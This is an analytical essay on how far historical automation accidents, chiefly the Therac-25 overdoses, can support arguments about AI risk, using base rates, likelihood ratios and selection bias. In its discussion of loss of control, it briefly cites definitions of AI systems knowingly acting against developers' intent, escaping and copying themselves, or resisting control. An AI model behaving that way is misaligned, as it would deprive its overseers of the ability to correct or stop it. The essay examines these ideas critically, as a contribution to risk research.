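# How much evidential weight historical automation accidents can bear in AI risk arguments

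## How past automation accidents enter arguments about AI

An automation accident is an unintended harmful event caused at least partly by a machine that controls or monitors a process. Such accidents began decades before today's AI systems, and people who write about AI risk often cite them, some as a warning and others as reassurance. For example, a radiation therapy machine killed patients in 1986. It ran a small program that engineers had written by hand, did only one job, and could not learn or work around the people in charge of it. Its failure may still hold a lesson for AI systems that differ from it in all these ways, but anyone who draws that lesson has to show how it applies.

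One of three examples that come up repeatedly is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several cancer patients in the United States and Canada massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Hi-News.ru's *Страшные истории на ночь* (2026), a Russian collection of "scary bedtime stories" about technology, draws the usual moral, that the developers trusted the software enough to remove some of the mechanical safeguards.

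Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people aboard, after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, suddenly flying by hand, held the aircraft in a stall until it hit the water. Writers cite the case as evidence of how automation affects the people who supervise it.

The remaining example is a set of failures in the computer systems that run pipelines, chemical plants and power grids. In the 2010 Enbridge pipeline spill in Michigan, control-room staff misread the alarms and pumped more oil into a line that had already ruptured.

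Much of the writing on AI also cites disasters that were not automation accidents in any useful sense, such as those of the space shuttle Challenger, the Titanic and the airship Hindenburg. A seal failed in one of Challenger's boosters, and the Titanic hit an iceberg. Any lessons from these disasters are about engineering or management in general.

### Four uses of the same history

The simplest arguments cite past accidents as a warning that complex systems fail. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, observe that even Challenger and Chernobyl can look predictable and preventable in retrospect. Unless someone acts, they write, there is no reason to think that AI will be any different. They reason that parts of a large system depend on each other in ways nobody fully sees, so a flaw in an AI component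 spreads to other parts and is hard to detect as it spreads. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) similarly cites Chernobyl and Three Mile Island as plants that had catastrophic or near-catastrophic accidents despite extensive safety measures. Much of the theory comes from Charles Perrow, who predicted in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that hazardous systems with "complex and tightly coupled" interactions would fail catastrophically, meaning roughly systems in which trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone understands it or can step in.

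Other writers cite accidents as a warning about organisations. Arnold and Toner also do this with the Boeing 737 MAX, which they note uses no machine learning. They emphasise that Boeing developed and tested the aircraft under extreme time pressure to compete with an Airbus model, and that two of the planes crashed, killing hundreds of people. Arnold and Toner expect the same pressure to push companies and armed forces into deploying AI that is not ready. Barkett, Graham and colleagues devote *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) to an argument of this kind, based on Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX. In The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026), the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge makes the argument briefly, calling a Hindenburg moment for AI "very plausible" because of commercial pressure.

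Another argument draws on early attempts at a technology. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, describes the Mars Observer, a probe that NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to orbit Mars. The best guess afterwards was that fuel vapour had leaked into the feed lines over eleven months and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes and an excellent grasp of the physics, but the first Mars Observer mission still failed. Yudkowsky expects a first attempt at superintelligence to go worse, because the people attempting it understand their machine far less well. Some risky first attempts do succeed. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website of his book with Nate Soares, describes how Enrico Fermi ran the first nuclear reactor under a university sports stand in 1942 without mishap, and credits Fermi's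 understanding of what was inside the pile.

Some writers also cite past accidents as reassurance, arguing that industries learn from them and become safer. Schneier and Ottenheimer (2023), in *Robots Are Already Killing People*, think aviation may be the best analogy for AI. Deaths in its first decades forced regulation, starting in the United States with the Air Commerce Act of 1926, and investigators now examine every airline crash closely. They also discuss steam boilers, which companies had claimed were too complex for hurried safety rules. Regulation followed a shoe factory disaster in 1905. A Knight First Amendment Institute essay that treats AI as a "normal technology" similarly cites the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge that led to new automatic halts on trading. Quiggin (2026), in *We don't need to panic about AI*, recalls that "the computer made a mistake" was a routine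 excuse in the 1960s, until people gradually understood that the fault lay in bad inputs and badly written programs.

These stories are reassuring only under certain conditions, and Schneier and Ottenheimer are fairly open about that. In their telling, rules came after disasters, and they want regulators to write the rules for AI before a disaster happens. Learning from accidents also requires that the industry survive them and that investigators can find out what happened, and aviation has met both conditions.

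Writers have drawn different lessons from Chernobyl, and the explosion alone does not settle which is correct. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* uses it to illustrate how safety measures fail to prevent catastrophe. Yudkowsky cites it as a design that "almost worked", for years, in the hands of engineers who took their jobs seriously. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, Perrow contrasted Chernobyl, Challenger and the Bhopal chemical leak with "normal accidents" because these three involved serious managerial failures and did not follow inevitably from the technology. If Perrow is right, Chernobyl is rather poor evidence that complexity alone brings catastrophe, and better evidence about management failures.

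Much of the argument on both sides assumes continuity between AI and older technologies. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies the lessons of past disasters to machine learning, concludes that AI systems are "not so novel" and criticizes developers who neglect what other high-risk fields have learned. The normal-technology essay starts from much the same premise but reaches an optimistic conclusion. Anyone who accepts the premise as support for warnings must also accept it as support for reassurances.

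### Three conclusions that need different support

Writers cite past automation accidents to argue for at least three different conclusions about AI, and an accident that supports one conclusion may not support another.

**Ordinary harmful failures.** The modest conclusion is that AI systems will injure or wrong individuals or small groups in normal use. Recent cases support this without older accidents such as those involving the Therac-25. By 2021, Arnold and Toner could list crashes of self-driving cars, wrongful arrests after false facial-recognition matches, and a racially biased algorithm that many hospitals used to identify high-risk patients. Grey and Segerie (2025) report in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, contains more than 1,000 real-world cases, including near misses. Because such failures already happen, older accidents add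 little evidence that they will occur, though they may help engineers prevent them.

**Large accidents.** A bolder conclusion is that an AI failure will kill a great many people or knock out something that a whole region depends on, without anyone intending it. Direct evidence is thinner here, so the older cases matter more. This is the main subject of Arnold and Toner's brief, and their method deserves a closer look. They write short fictional scenarios, most of which take their inspiration from real incidents, and sort them by type of failure:

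- *robustness*: unusual inputs make the system malfunction;
- *specification*: the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended;
- *assurance*: people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

In one robustness scenario, a chemical company installs a control system trained on millions of hours of plant data. The system proves highly reliable, and the operators come to trust it. Months later, a windstorm disrupts several sensors, but the system still reads "safe". The exhaust vents stay open, and a cloud of chlorine drifts toward the city centre.

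Each link in that chain is believable, and real incidents support some of them (the Enbridge spill appears in an endnote on how readily users trust automation). But a scenario cannot show how often all the links would occur together, and the historical cases do not show how large such an accident could become. Arnold and Toner suggest that AI failures might grow because one model may run in many places at once, so a flaw in a single image-recognition algorithm could make any car in a fleet crash. This argument is sensible, but it rests on the design of AI products and draws little on Challenger. The historical cases are even further from supporting claims about "catastrophic" harms, a term Grey and Segerie reserve for those that affect about a tenth of the world's population, far more than any automation accident has affected.

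**Loss of control over advanced AI.** This argument concludes that an AI system will act against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and that they will be unable to stop or correct it. Grey and Segerie distinguish this from accidents, which they define as cases where humans or AI systems cause harm without realising it. In their definition of misalignment, the system knowingly acts against its developers' intent. The normal-technology essay starts from a much more optimistic view but makes nearly the same distinction, classing an AI agent that "escapes" and copies itself as misaligned. According to a Lawfare discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, their case for extinction depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system. An overdose from a radiation machine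 is not direct evidence on any of these questions.

The language of accident reports can hide the difference between a machine that malfunctions and one that acts for reasons of its own. Schneier and Ottenheimer describe the death of Kenji Urada, whom a malfunctioning robot killed at Kawasaki Heavy Industries in 1981. They quote a legal scholar, Gabriel Hallevy, who wrote that the robot "determined" that pushing the worker into another machine was the most efficient way to remove a threat. An industrial robot of 1981 repeated programmed movements. It had no concept of a threat and did not compare ways of removing one. Hallevy's wording makes a mechanical accident look like early evidence of machines choosing to harm people. Arnold and Toner's brief contains a milder case. They mention that an AI system might actively resist control, by design or through a learned strategy, and then illustrate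 the danger with a fictional autopilot whose stabilising feature damps the pilots' sudden movements of the control wheel. That scenario supports the claim that operators may be unable to intervene in time, but it is not evidence that a system would come to resist them for reasons of its own.

The same mistake occurs in the other direction. Schneier and Ottenheimer ask why anyone should worry about a theoretical superintelligence when there are more immediate problems, and Hi-News.ru introduces its horror stories by suggesting that danger often comes from somewhere other than the AI uprising people fear. Both are reasonable pleas for attention to ordinary failures, but neither is evidence that advanced AI will stay under control, since ordinary failures and loss of control can both occur.

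History also offers less reassurance as the conclusions get more severe. An industry can learn from a crash, but Grey and Segerie point out that humanity cannot, by definition, learn from an existential catastrophe. Joe Carlsmith has a fair reply, which a reader quoted in the comments on Yudkowsky's post: developers "do still get to learn from non-existential failures". They might not learn enough, though, and another commenter complained that one could not tell from the historical analogies how much would carry over.

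### Base rates, exposure and likelihood ratios

Three terms from probability make it easier to ask how far an accident should move anyone's opinion.

A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurs in a defined class of situations, called the *reference class*, before anyone considers the details of the present case. For the Mars Observer, the reference class might be all missions to Mars or all first flights of a new spacecraft design, and the two would give different rates. A list of failures gives no rate because it leaves out the successes. Chicago Pile-1 therefore matters to the argument from early attempts because it went well, whatever the reason.

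*Exposure* is the number of flights, treatments, operating hours or runs in which an accident could have happened. It is the denominator of an accident rate, and popular writing usually leaves it out. Schneier and Ottenheimer report 41 recorded deaths from workplace robots in the United States from 1992 to 2017, and more than 40 deaths in which Tesla's Autopilot was implicated. These are counts, and turning them into rates requires exposure. To use invented figures, if an average of 50,000 robots were at work over those 26 years, the exposure would be 1.3 million robot-years and the rate about 3 deaths per 100,000 robot-years. With 200,000 robots, the same 41 deaths would give a quarter of that rate. For Autopilot, the missing figures are the distance driven and the death rate of human drivers on comparable roads.

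Arnold and Toner expect AI to cause more accidents than the space shuttle or nuclear power did, partly because AI will be everywhere, with endless opportunities for something to go wrong. Exposure also explains what is right in this argument. If a system fails dangerously once in a million uses, ten million uses will produce about ten failures, and a billion will produce about a thousand. The number of accidents can therefore rise steeply while each use stays as safe as before, and a reader who sees only the count may conclude that the technology is getting more dangerous.

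The *likelihood ratio* measures the force of a piece of evidence. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. The arithmetic is easiest in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Someone who gives a claim about AI a probability of 10% puts the odds at 1 to 9. Evidence that is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false raises those odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. That is a real change, though the claim is still more likely false than true. Reassuring evidence lowers the odds in the same way. A long safe record that is only a third as probable if the claim is true as if it is false would reduce the original odds to 1 to 27, a probability of a little under 4%.

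When evidence is equally probable whether a claim is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, no matter how vivid the evidence is or how many people died. Suppose the claim is that advanced AI will one day escape human control. A badly programmed radiation machine seems no less likely to have killed patients in 1986 if that claim is false, so the deaths by themselves leave a 10% estimate at 10%. The improvement in airline safety is not evidence against the claim either, because aviation would presumably have become safer in either case.

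The result is different for a claim about people, such as the claim that engineers who come to trust a program tend to remove the independent safeguards around it. If this is true, an accident like those involving the Therac-25 is more probable than it would otherwise be, and the ratio rises above 1. Because the claim is about engineers rather than radiation machines, it could also apply to engineers who build AI.

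## What a single accident can show, tested on the Therac-25

How far above 1 the ratio rises depends on what the accident is supposed to show. Someone who cites a single accident may be making any of five claims, listed here roughly from the weakest to the strongest:

- *Possibility*: this kind of failure can happen. One well-documented case is enough.
- *Mechanism*: it happens through these particular steps. This needs evidence about causes, such as logs, a reproduction of the fault, or a similar machine in which one step was missing and no harm followed. It does not need a second accident.
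- *Rate*: it happens this often. This needs a complete count of the accidents and a figure for exposure.
- *Trend*: it is becoming more or less frequent. This needs rates from at least two periods, counted in the same way.
- *Transfer*: it will happen in a different system. This needs a reason to think that the conditions behind the mechanism exist there too.

The Therac-25 is a fair test of what one case can show, because its record is unusually detailed. Most of what we know about it comes from Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), which draws on lawsuits, letters and the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

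### The machine and its six known overdoses

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25 to treat cancer in two ways. For tumours near the surface, it fired electrons at the patient, and magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration. For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, which then passed through a filter. The filter absorbed so much that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam's path. The great danger in such a design was that the beam could fire at X-ray strength with the wrong equipment in front of it.

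An earlier model, the Therac-20, guarded against this with separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, devices that keep the beam off when something is out of position. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. One programmer wrote the software over several years, building on code from an older model, the Therac-6. The software also contained routines from the Therac-20, which AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know. AECL excluded programming errors from its March 1983 safety analysis on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, and the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying either figure.

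AECL installed eleven machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. Some had been running without apparent incident since 1983 when the first of six known overdoses occurred. A normal single dose is around 200 rads, and the estimates that Leveson and Turner collected are far higher:

| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome | Software fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Unknown |
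| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip injury; died of cancer that November | Unknown |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Chronic ulcer, skin grafts; survived | Unknown |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died of the overdose after five months | Editing error |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's later test | Died of the overdose after three weeks | Editing error |
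| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April, already terminally ill with cancer | Counter overflow |

At Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-ray when the prescription called for "e" for electrons, a common slip because most patients there had X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed return through the remaining fields and switched on the beam. By then the program had begun setting the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds. It should have checked for edits throughout that time, but it checked only while a certain flag was set and cleared that flag after its first pass through a delay routine, so it missed any later edit. A separate part of the program picked up the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position. The patient therefore received a beam with X-ray settings through equipment meant for electrons. Only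 a fast typist could finish the edit in eight seconds, which is probably why a practised operator triggered the fault and AECL's engineers, who tested the machine for a day, did not.

The console displayed "Malfunction 54" and a "treatment pause", the milder of two kinds of shutdown. The operator's manual did not explain the code. An AECL technician later said it meant that the dose was either too high or too low. The dose display showed 6 units out of the 202 requested, because the concentrated beam had overwhelmed the sensors. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, as she normally did after a pause. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, and a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The intercom at Tyler was broken that day and the video monitor was unplugged, so the operator could not see or hear the patient, who was already burned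 and was getting up from the table when the second shot hit him.

AECL suggested an electrical fault. An independent engineering firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, with the same result. She and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked at the console until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will.

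A different fault caused the last accident, at Yakima. While the machine was being set up, the program ran one routine several hundred times, and each pass added one to a counter. The program checked the turntable's position only when the counter was not zero. But the counter was a single byte, with a maximum of 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed the "set" button just as this happened. The turntable was still in the position for aiming, with only a mirror in the beam's path, and the full beam came on. AECL fixed the fault by setting the counter to a fixed nonzero value on each pass instead of adding one.

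Through most of this period AECL denied that its machine could overdose patients. After the first accident, the physicist at Marietta asked whether the Therac-25 could fire electrons without spreading the beam, and three days later AECL's engineers told him it could not. After Hamilton, the company blamed a microswitch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It modified the switches and announced that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". Staff at Yakima believed that figure when they investigated their first patient's burns, and even X-rayed her heating pad. AECL wrote to them that no malfunction could have caused the damage and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. Hager said AECL staff also told him they knew of no overexposures, although the company had already investigated the Hamilton accident. Canadian regulators had asked AECL in November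 1985 to make dose malfunctions shut the machine down fully. AECL instead reduced the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three.

### What nobody has established

No official investigation of the accidents took place, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* (1995), an appendix to the textbook *Safeware*. Leveson and Turner had to infer most of what they wrote about AECL's development methods from letters and testimony. They could learn nothing about the programmer's background.

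They also found no way to determine which software errors caused the first three accidents. An FDA official thought that the counter overflow had probably caused the one at Hamilton. A year later, in the magazine article *Fatal Dose*, Rose (1994) stated as fact that the overflow had caused the Hamilton accident and both accidents at Yakima. The two Yakima patients had similar striped burns, which makes part of this claim plausible, but nobody has demonstrated it. Only three of the six accidents have a well-established software fault, and those three involve two different faults.

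AECL disputed the 1993 account, which is the main source. It told Rose that the article was inaccurate in places and gave the company too little credit for responding quickly, but declined to say which parts were wrong. The account is not fully independent, because Leveson had been an expert witness in two of the lawsuits, but much of its evidence consists of AECL's own letters and sworn testimony.

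### How far the case supports each claim

The Therac-25 shows that software can deliver a lethal overdose even after it has passed its tests and treated patients for years. Someone in early 1985 might have thought this impossible, given the machine's good record. According to Leveson, the software had worked "tens of thousands of times" before it overdosed anyone, and Rose puts the figure at 20,000 irradiations for the Marietta machine alone. But one overdose is enough to disprove a claim that such overdoses cannot happen, and the ones at Tyler are not in serious doubt, since Hager and then AECL reproduced the fault.

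The good record was also weaker evidence of safety than it looked. By a standard rule of thumb, a run of *n* uses without an accident is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any accident rate up to about 3/*n*. For 20,000 irradiations, that upper limit is about one in 6,700. If AECL's figure of four in a billion was meant as a probability per treatment, supporting it from experience alone would take about 750 million treatments without an accident. The same arithmetic applies when someone cites an AI system's clean record as reassurance.

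The evidence on mechanism is also strong. Short retellings tend to omit that the Therac-20 contained the same editing error. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that fuses and breakers on the Therac-20 used for training tripped whenever a new class of students arrived. He traced this to the unusual ways the students edited their input. The hardware kept the beam off, and nobody was hurt. This is close to a controlled comparison, because both machines had the same fault but only the Therac-20 had independent protection.

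Rose describes a test at Yakima that strengthens the comparison. In 1987 AECL fitted the machine with a hardware monitor that cut off the beam when it detected an excessive pulse. The hospital's physicist and an AECL representative then tried to cause an accident by disconnecting safety mechanisms one by one, reactivating the cursor key and reloading the old software, but the monitor still shut the machine down. Together, the two comparisons make a good case that the lack of hardware protection turned a nuisance into a lethal fault.

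People who agree on this chain of events can still disagree about which link matters most. Leveson and Turner call the user interface "really a side issue". *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), a medical physicist's account in the magazine *IEEE Computer*, lists the poor interface and the obscure error message among the causes, along with the software bugs. It adds that the machine failed to shut itself down permanently after detecting that something was very wrong. That failure matters because one key could restart the machine, which is how the first Tyler patient was hit a second time. The change Canadian regulators had requested four months earlier would have removed that option, but it would not have prevented the first shot.

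The Therac-25 accidents are best known for their coding errors, which are atypical of computer-related accidents. Leveson and Turner call the accidents "fairly unique" in this respect. Most computer-related accidents, they write, come from faulty requirements, because the people who specified what the program should do left something out or mishandled some condition. Leveson's review thirty years later, *The Therac-25* (2017), finds that this is still true of almost all accidents involving software. Anyone who wants the Therac-25 to represent software accidents in general should therefore rely less on the bugs and more on the missing interlocks, the trust in an unsupported number and the neglected complaints. Whether the bugs count as coding errors also depends on how far back one traces the cause. Nothing in the program seems to have compared the beam settings with the turntable's position,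 and that omission looks more like a faulty requirement.

The case gives almost no information about the rate of such accidents, because estimates of how much the machines were used vary widely. The eleven machines came into use at different times from 1983 onwards, so by January 1987 they had perhaps 15 to 45 machine-years of service in total. The Marietta machine performed 20,000 irradiations in about six months, or 40,000 a year. Tyler treated just over 500 patients in two years, which at an assumed 25 sessions each is only about 6,000 sessions a year. Part of the gap may be because one session can include several irradiations. Combining the low figures gives 90,000 uses and combining the high ones gives 1.8 million, so the six overdoses could mean one in 15,000 uses or one in 300,000.

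Chance widens the range further. Even if exposure were known exactly, six observed accidents would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a long-run average of anywhere from about 2 to 13 accidents for the same exposure. With this uncertainty included, the estimate runs from one in about 7,000 to one in about 800,000, a factor of more than 100.

Even that range is probably too narrow, because it treats the six accidents as independent and the count as complete. The two at Tyler involved the same fault, hospital and operator. Staff at Yakima took about a year to recognise their first overdose, so milder ones elsewhere may have passed unnoticed. Leveson and Turner cite a government estimate that the FDA learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Even the true rate would describe only one model with particular faults, not radiation machines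 or safety-critical software in general.

There is some evidence that accidents with this one model became rarer. Rose reports none between the repairs of 1987 and the middle of 1994. Even if only half the machines stayed in service and the earlier rate was as low as six accidents in 45 machine-years, about five more overdoses would have been expected in that period had the rate not changed. The repairs very likely worked, but this is no evidence about whether software accidents in general were becoming rarer.

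Leveson argued in 2017 that the Therac-25 was "simply the first of many", and pointed to later radiation overdoses, including some that newspapers reported in 2010. These later cases make it harder to dismiss the Therac-25 as a freak event, but they can't establish a trend without a count of treatments. The same article gives a better example of a trend. The US Navy lost a submarine every three years on average before it created a special safety programme in 1963, and lost none of the submarines in that programme over the next 54 years.

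Official totals can mislead as well. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted 1,635 recalls of medical devices in the fiscal years 1983 to 1988. The annual number never exceeded 200 before 1985, and afterwards it stayed near or above 300. GAO could only speculate that devices might have become more dangerous or more numerous, or that companies might have become quicker to recall them.

The Therac-20 shared a purpose and some of its code with the Therac-25, yet the same error was harmless in the Therac-20 and lethal in the Therac-25. It would have been wrong to infer from the Therac-20's clean record that the code was safe, or from the deaths at Tyler that Therac-20 patients were in equal danger. Leveson concludes that safety is a quality of the system in which software is used, not of the software itself. Since the outcome did not carry over between two such similar machines, anyone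 who applies it to an AI system needs an argument about what that system and the Therac-25 have in common.

### Who still needs an existence proof

A sceptic may reply that proving such an accident possible should change nobody's mind, because everyone knows that software has faults and that machines sometimes kill people. That is true of people who already accepted the point. In August 1981, nearly four years before the first overdose, GAO warned in *Software Used in Medical Devices Needs Better Controls To Avoid Compromising Patient Safety* that medical device software was emerging as "a troublesome area". Readers who took that warning seriously had little to learn from the mere fact of an accident.

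AECL had a great deal to learn from the accident. In a hypothetical 100,000 treatments, the probability of at least one overdose is 0.04% if the chance per treatment is four in a billion, and 63% if the chance is one in 100,000, a figure invented for comparison. The likelihood ratio is therefore almost 1,600 in favor of the higher rate. But for someone deciding between one in 100,000 and one in 50,000, the ratio is only about 1.4 in favor of the higher rate.

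An existence proof therefore works mainly against someone who has denied the possibility, or come close to denying it. Few people in the AI debate deny that a tested system can seriously hurt someone. Even Schneier and Ottenheimer, who have doubts about superintelligence, accept that. People do dispute whether advanced AI could escape human control, but the overdoses have no bearing on that question.

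People can also deny a danger by leaving it out of the calculation. AECL's analysts wrote that any residual software errors "are not included in the analysis", without claiming that there were none. The company later treated such analyses as grounds for confidence. Leveson wrote in 2017 that every software accident she had investigated or read about in 30 years had been preceded by a risk assessment used to persuade decision makers that the accident could not occur. Accident investigators see only the assessments that failed, so this does not show that most assessments fail, but it does show that a numerical estimate can omit the failure that matters. An AI developer might likewise agree that its system could do serious harm, then publish a risk estimate that gives no weight to undiscovered faults because testing found no faults. The Therac-25 case is a fair reason to object to that omission,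 but it cannot be used to calculate the risk from those faults.

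## How selection shapes the record of accidents

The Therac-25 accidents are unusually well documented for software accidents. Most accidents leave no such record, and some are never noticed. *Selection bias* is the error that arises when how people choose cases to examine is related to the outcome. It can distort reassurances as well as warnings.

### Six filters between an event and an example

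An accident passes through at least six filters before a writer on AI cites it. The list below draws on *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a similar filtering process for AI incidents.

- *Occurrence.* Many faults do no harm, because a safeguard or an alert operator stops them first. Accident records leave these out, which makes a given fault look more dangerous than it is.
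- *Detection.* Someone has to notice the harm and connect it with a machine. Nobody misses an explosion, but a credit-scoring model could penalise people in certain postcodes for years before anyone saw a pattern. The record therefore leans towards sudden, visible harm, and the total is too low.
- *Reporting.* Someone has to tell an outsider. British law compels this for certain malfunctions. HSE's *Dangerous occurrences*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, covers radiography equipment that fails to return its radioactive source to the shielded position. Employers must report this even if the radiation reached nobody. Where no such law exists, companies can keep quiet, so a closely regulated industry may look worse than a lax one.
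- *Investigation.* Investigators have time for only some cases and tend to choose the deadly or puzzling ones. A long inquiry will usually turn up bad decisions, but a long inquiry into a safe plant might turn up plenty too. This makes accidents look more tightly bound to bad management than they may be.
- *Publication.* Journalists look for what is new and dramatic, and a legal settlement can keep a case out of print. Victims who are well-off, vocal and English-speaking are likelier to get a hearing.
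- *Repetition.* Writers reuse the cases their readers already know, and details that blur the moral drop out.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that such biases multiply from one stage to the next, so modest ones can produce a large distortion. Suppose that dramatic and dull accidents are equally common, and that each of the five filters after occurrence lets through 80% of the dramatic ones but only 40% of the dull ones. About 33% of the dramatic accidents and 1% of the dull ones would pass all five filters, so dramatic accidents would seem 32 times as common as dull ones.

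Relying on the surviving cases will lead someone to underestimate how many accidents occurred, and probably to overestimate how severe a typical one was.

### What accidents have in common, and what safe plants share with them

People who study disasters look for what the disasters have in common, but places where nothing went wrong may share the same features.

Social scientists call choosing cases by their outcome "selecting on the dependent variable." In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) retested the arguments of three highly regarded studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and the conclusions changed each time. In one example, suppressing trade unions seemed to help economies grow when researchers looked only at the fastest-growing developing countries, but the pattern largely disappeared when slower-growing countries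 were included. In their textbook *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994), Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba also told researchers to avoid designs in which every case has the same outcome.

Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 chemical plants operate under severe schedule pressure, and that ten plants have accidents, nine of them under pressure. The accident rate is 0.1% both for the pressured plants (9 of 9,000) and for the others (1 of 1,000), so pressure doesn't predict accidents in this example. But an investigator who reads only the ten accident reports will find pressure in 90% of cases and could mistake it for a risk factor.

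The investigator has found that the probability of pressure given an accident, P(pressure | accident), is 90%. Someone deciding whether to worry about a pressured plant needs to compare the probability of an accident given pressure, P(accident | pressure), with the accident rate at relaxed plants. Pressure is present at 9 of the 10 plants that had accidents and at 8,991 of the 9,990 that did not. Both proportions are 90%, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and pressure does not predict accidents.

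The same ten accident reports are compatible with very different conclusions, depending on how common pressure is among all the plants:

| Plants under pressure, out of 10,000 | Accident rate under pressure | Accident rate without pressure | Risk under pressure compared with no pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | The same |
| 5,000 | 0.18% | 0.02% | 9 times as high |
| 9,900 | 0.09% | 1% | One-eleventh as high |

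Nothing in the accident reports tells the investigator which row is correct. For that, somebody has to visit plants that have not had accidents.

Arguments about organisations that cite Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX are open to the objection that they select only cases that ended badly. Arnold and Toner may well be right that commercial pressure makes accidents more likely, but their example of the 737 MAX would be stronger evidence if they also gave a figure for how often manufacturers rush an aircraft into service and nothing goes wrong.

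Researchers who work with case studies reply, with good reason, that an investigator can often trace how an accident happened step by step, using logs, physical damage and tests that reproduce the fault. This evidence comes from inside the case and does not depend on how the case was chosen. Some claims even call for choosing cases with the bad outcome. If a company claims that its type of plant explodes only when operators are badly trained, the obvious test is to examine explosions, since one with well-trained operators would refute the claim.

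The reply has limits, though, because working out which step mattered usually takes a contrast. In the Therac-25 case, the best contrast was an older machine that had the same error but hurt nobody. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, argue that selection bias should concern qualitative researchers even if they don't wish to generalise beyond their cases. They warn of "complexification based on extreme cases", which is roughly explaining an extreme outcome by piling up circumstances peculiar to it. Readers of an accident report that lists twenty contributing factors can easily make this mistake, since some of those factors may have contributed nothing.

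### Thirty-four control-system failures

Engineers who work on industrial control systems have relied for three decades on one small collection of failures. HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a booklet whose first edition appeared in 1995, analyses 34 incidents and assigns each a primary cause according to the stage at which the main mistake was made. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, a trade summary, gives the results as percentages, from which the underlying counts are easy to recover:

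| Stage of the primary cause | Incidents | Share given |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% |

These figures help engineers decide where to look for mistakes, and they fit Leveson's view that faulty requirements cause more software accidents than faulty code. But they are weak estimates for control systems in general. Even if the 34 incidents were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share due to specification would run from about 29% to 61%.

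The incidents in HSE's booklet were probably not a random sample. HSE describes the booklet's main purpose as raising awareness, through case studies in which "obvious defects could have been prevented". Choosing cases this way is sensible for teaching, but it tends to leave out failures that were obscure or hard to prevent. The percentages also give the chance that an incident had a bad specification, whereas a plant owner trying to predict incidents would want to know the chance that a bad specification leads to one.

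Others repeated the figures without the caution. FMLink concluded from the 34 incidents that about three-fifths of "all control system failures" are built in before operation begins. IPESearch's *Endress Hauser safety system design*, an article promoting an equipment supplier, told readers that on the day their plant starts up, 59% of the root causes of a future dangerous fault "have already been designed in". That 59% is 20 of the 34 incidents. Another trade article, IPESearch's *Avoiding errors when designing safety systems* (2024), still counted the booklet among the most cited publications on functional safety. HSE has not changed the analysis since 1995 and considers its findings still valid despite substantial advances in the technology. The findings may still be valid, but 34 incidents from before 1995 cannot show that they apply to newer technology.

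### When an attack enters the count

Lists of control-system failures often mix accidents with attacks. The blackout of 14 August 2003 was an accident. A software fault stopped the alarm system in the control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio. The operators did not know this, and for more than an hour they missed the signs of trouble as power lines sagged into trees and shut off. The failures then spread across the grid until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power.

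In early 2000, Vitek Boden caused sewage pumps in Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, to malfunction by sending radio commands to the pumping stations. He had worked for the company that installed the pumps' new control equipment and had failed to get a job with the local council. Engineers at first looked for faults in the equipment. Around 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks and waterways, and Boden went to prison.

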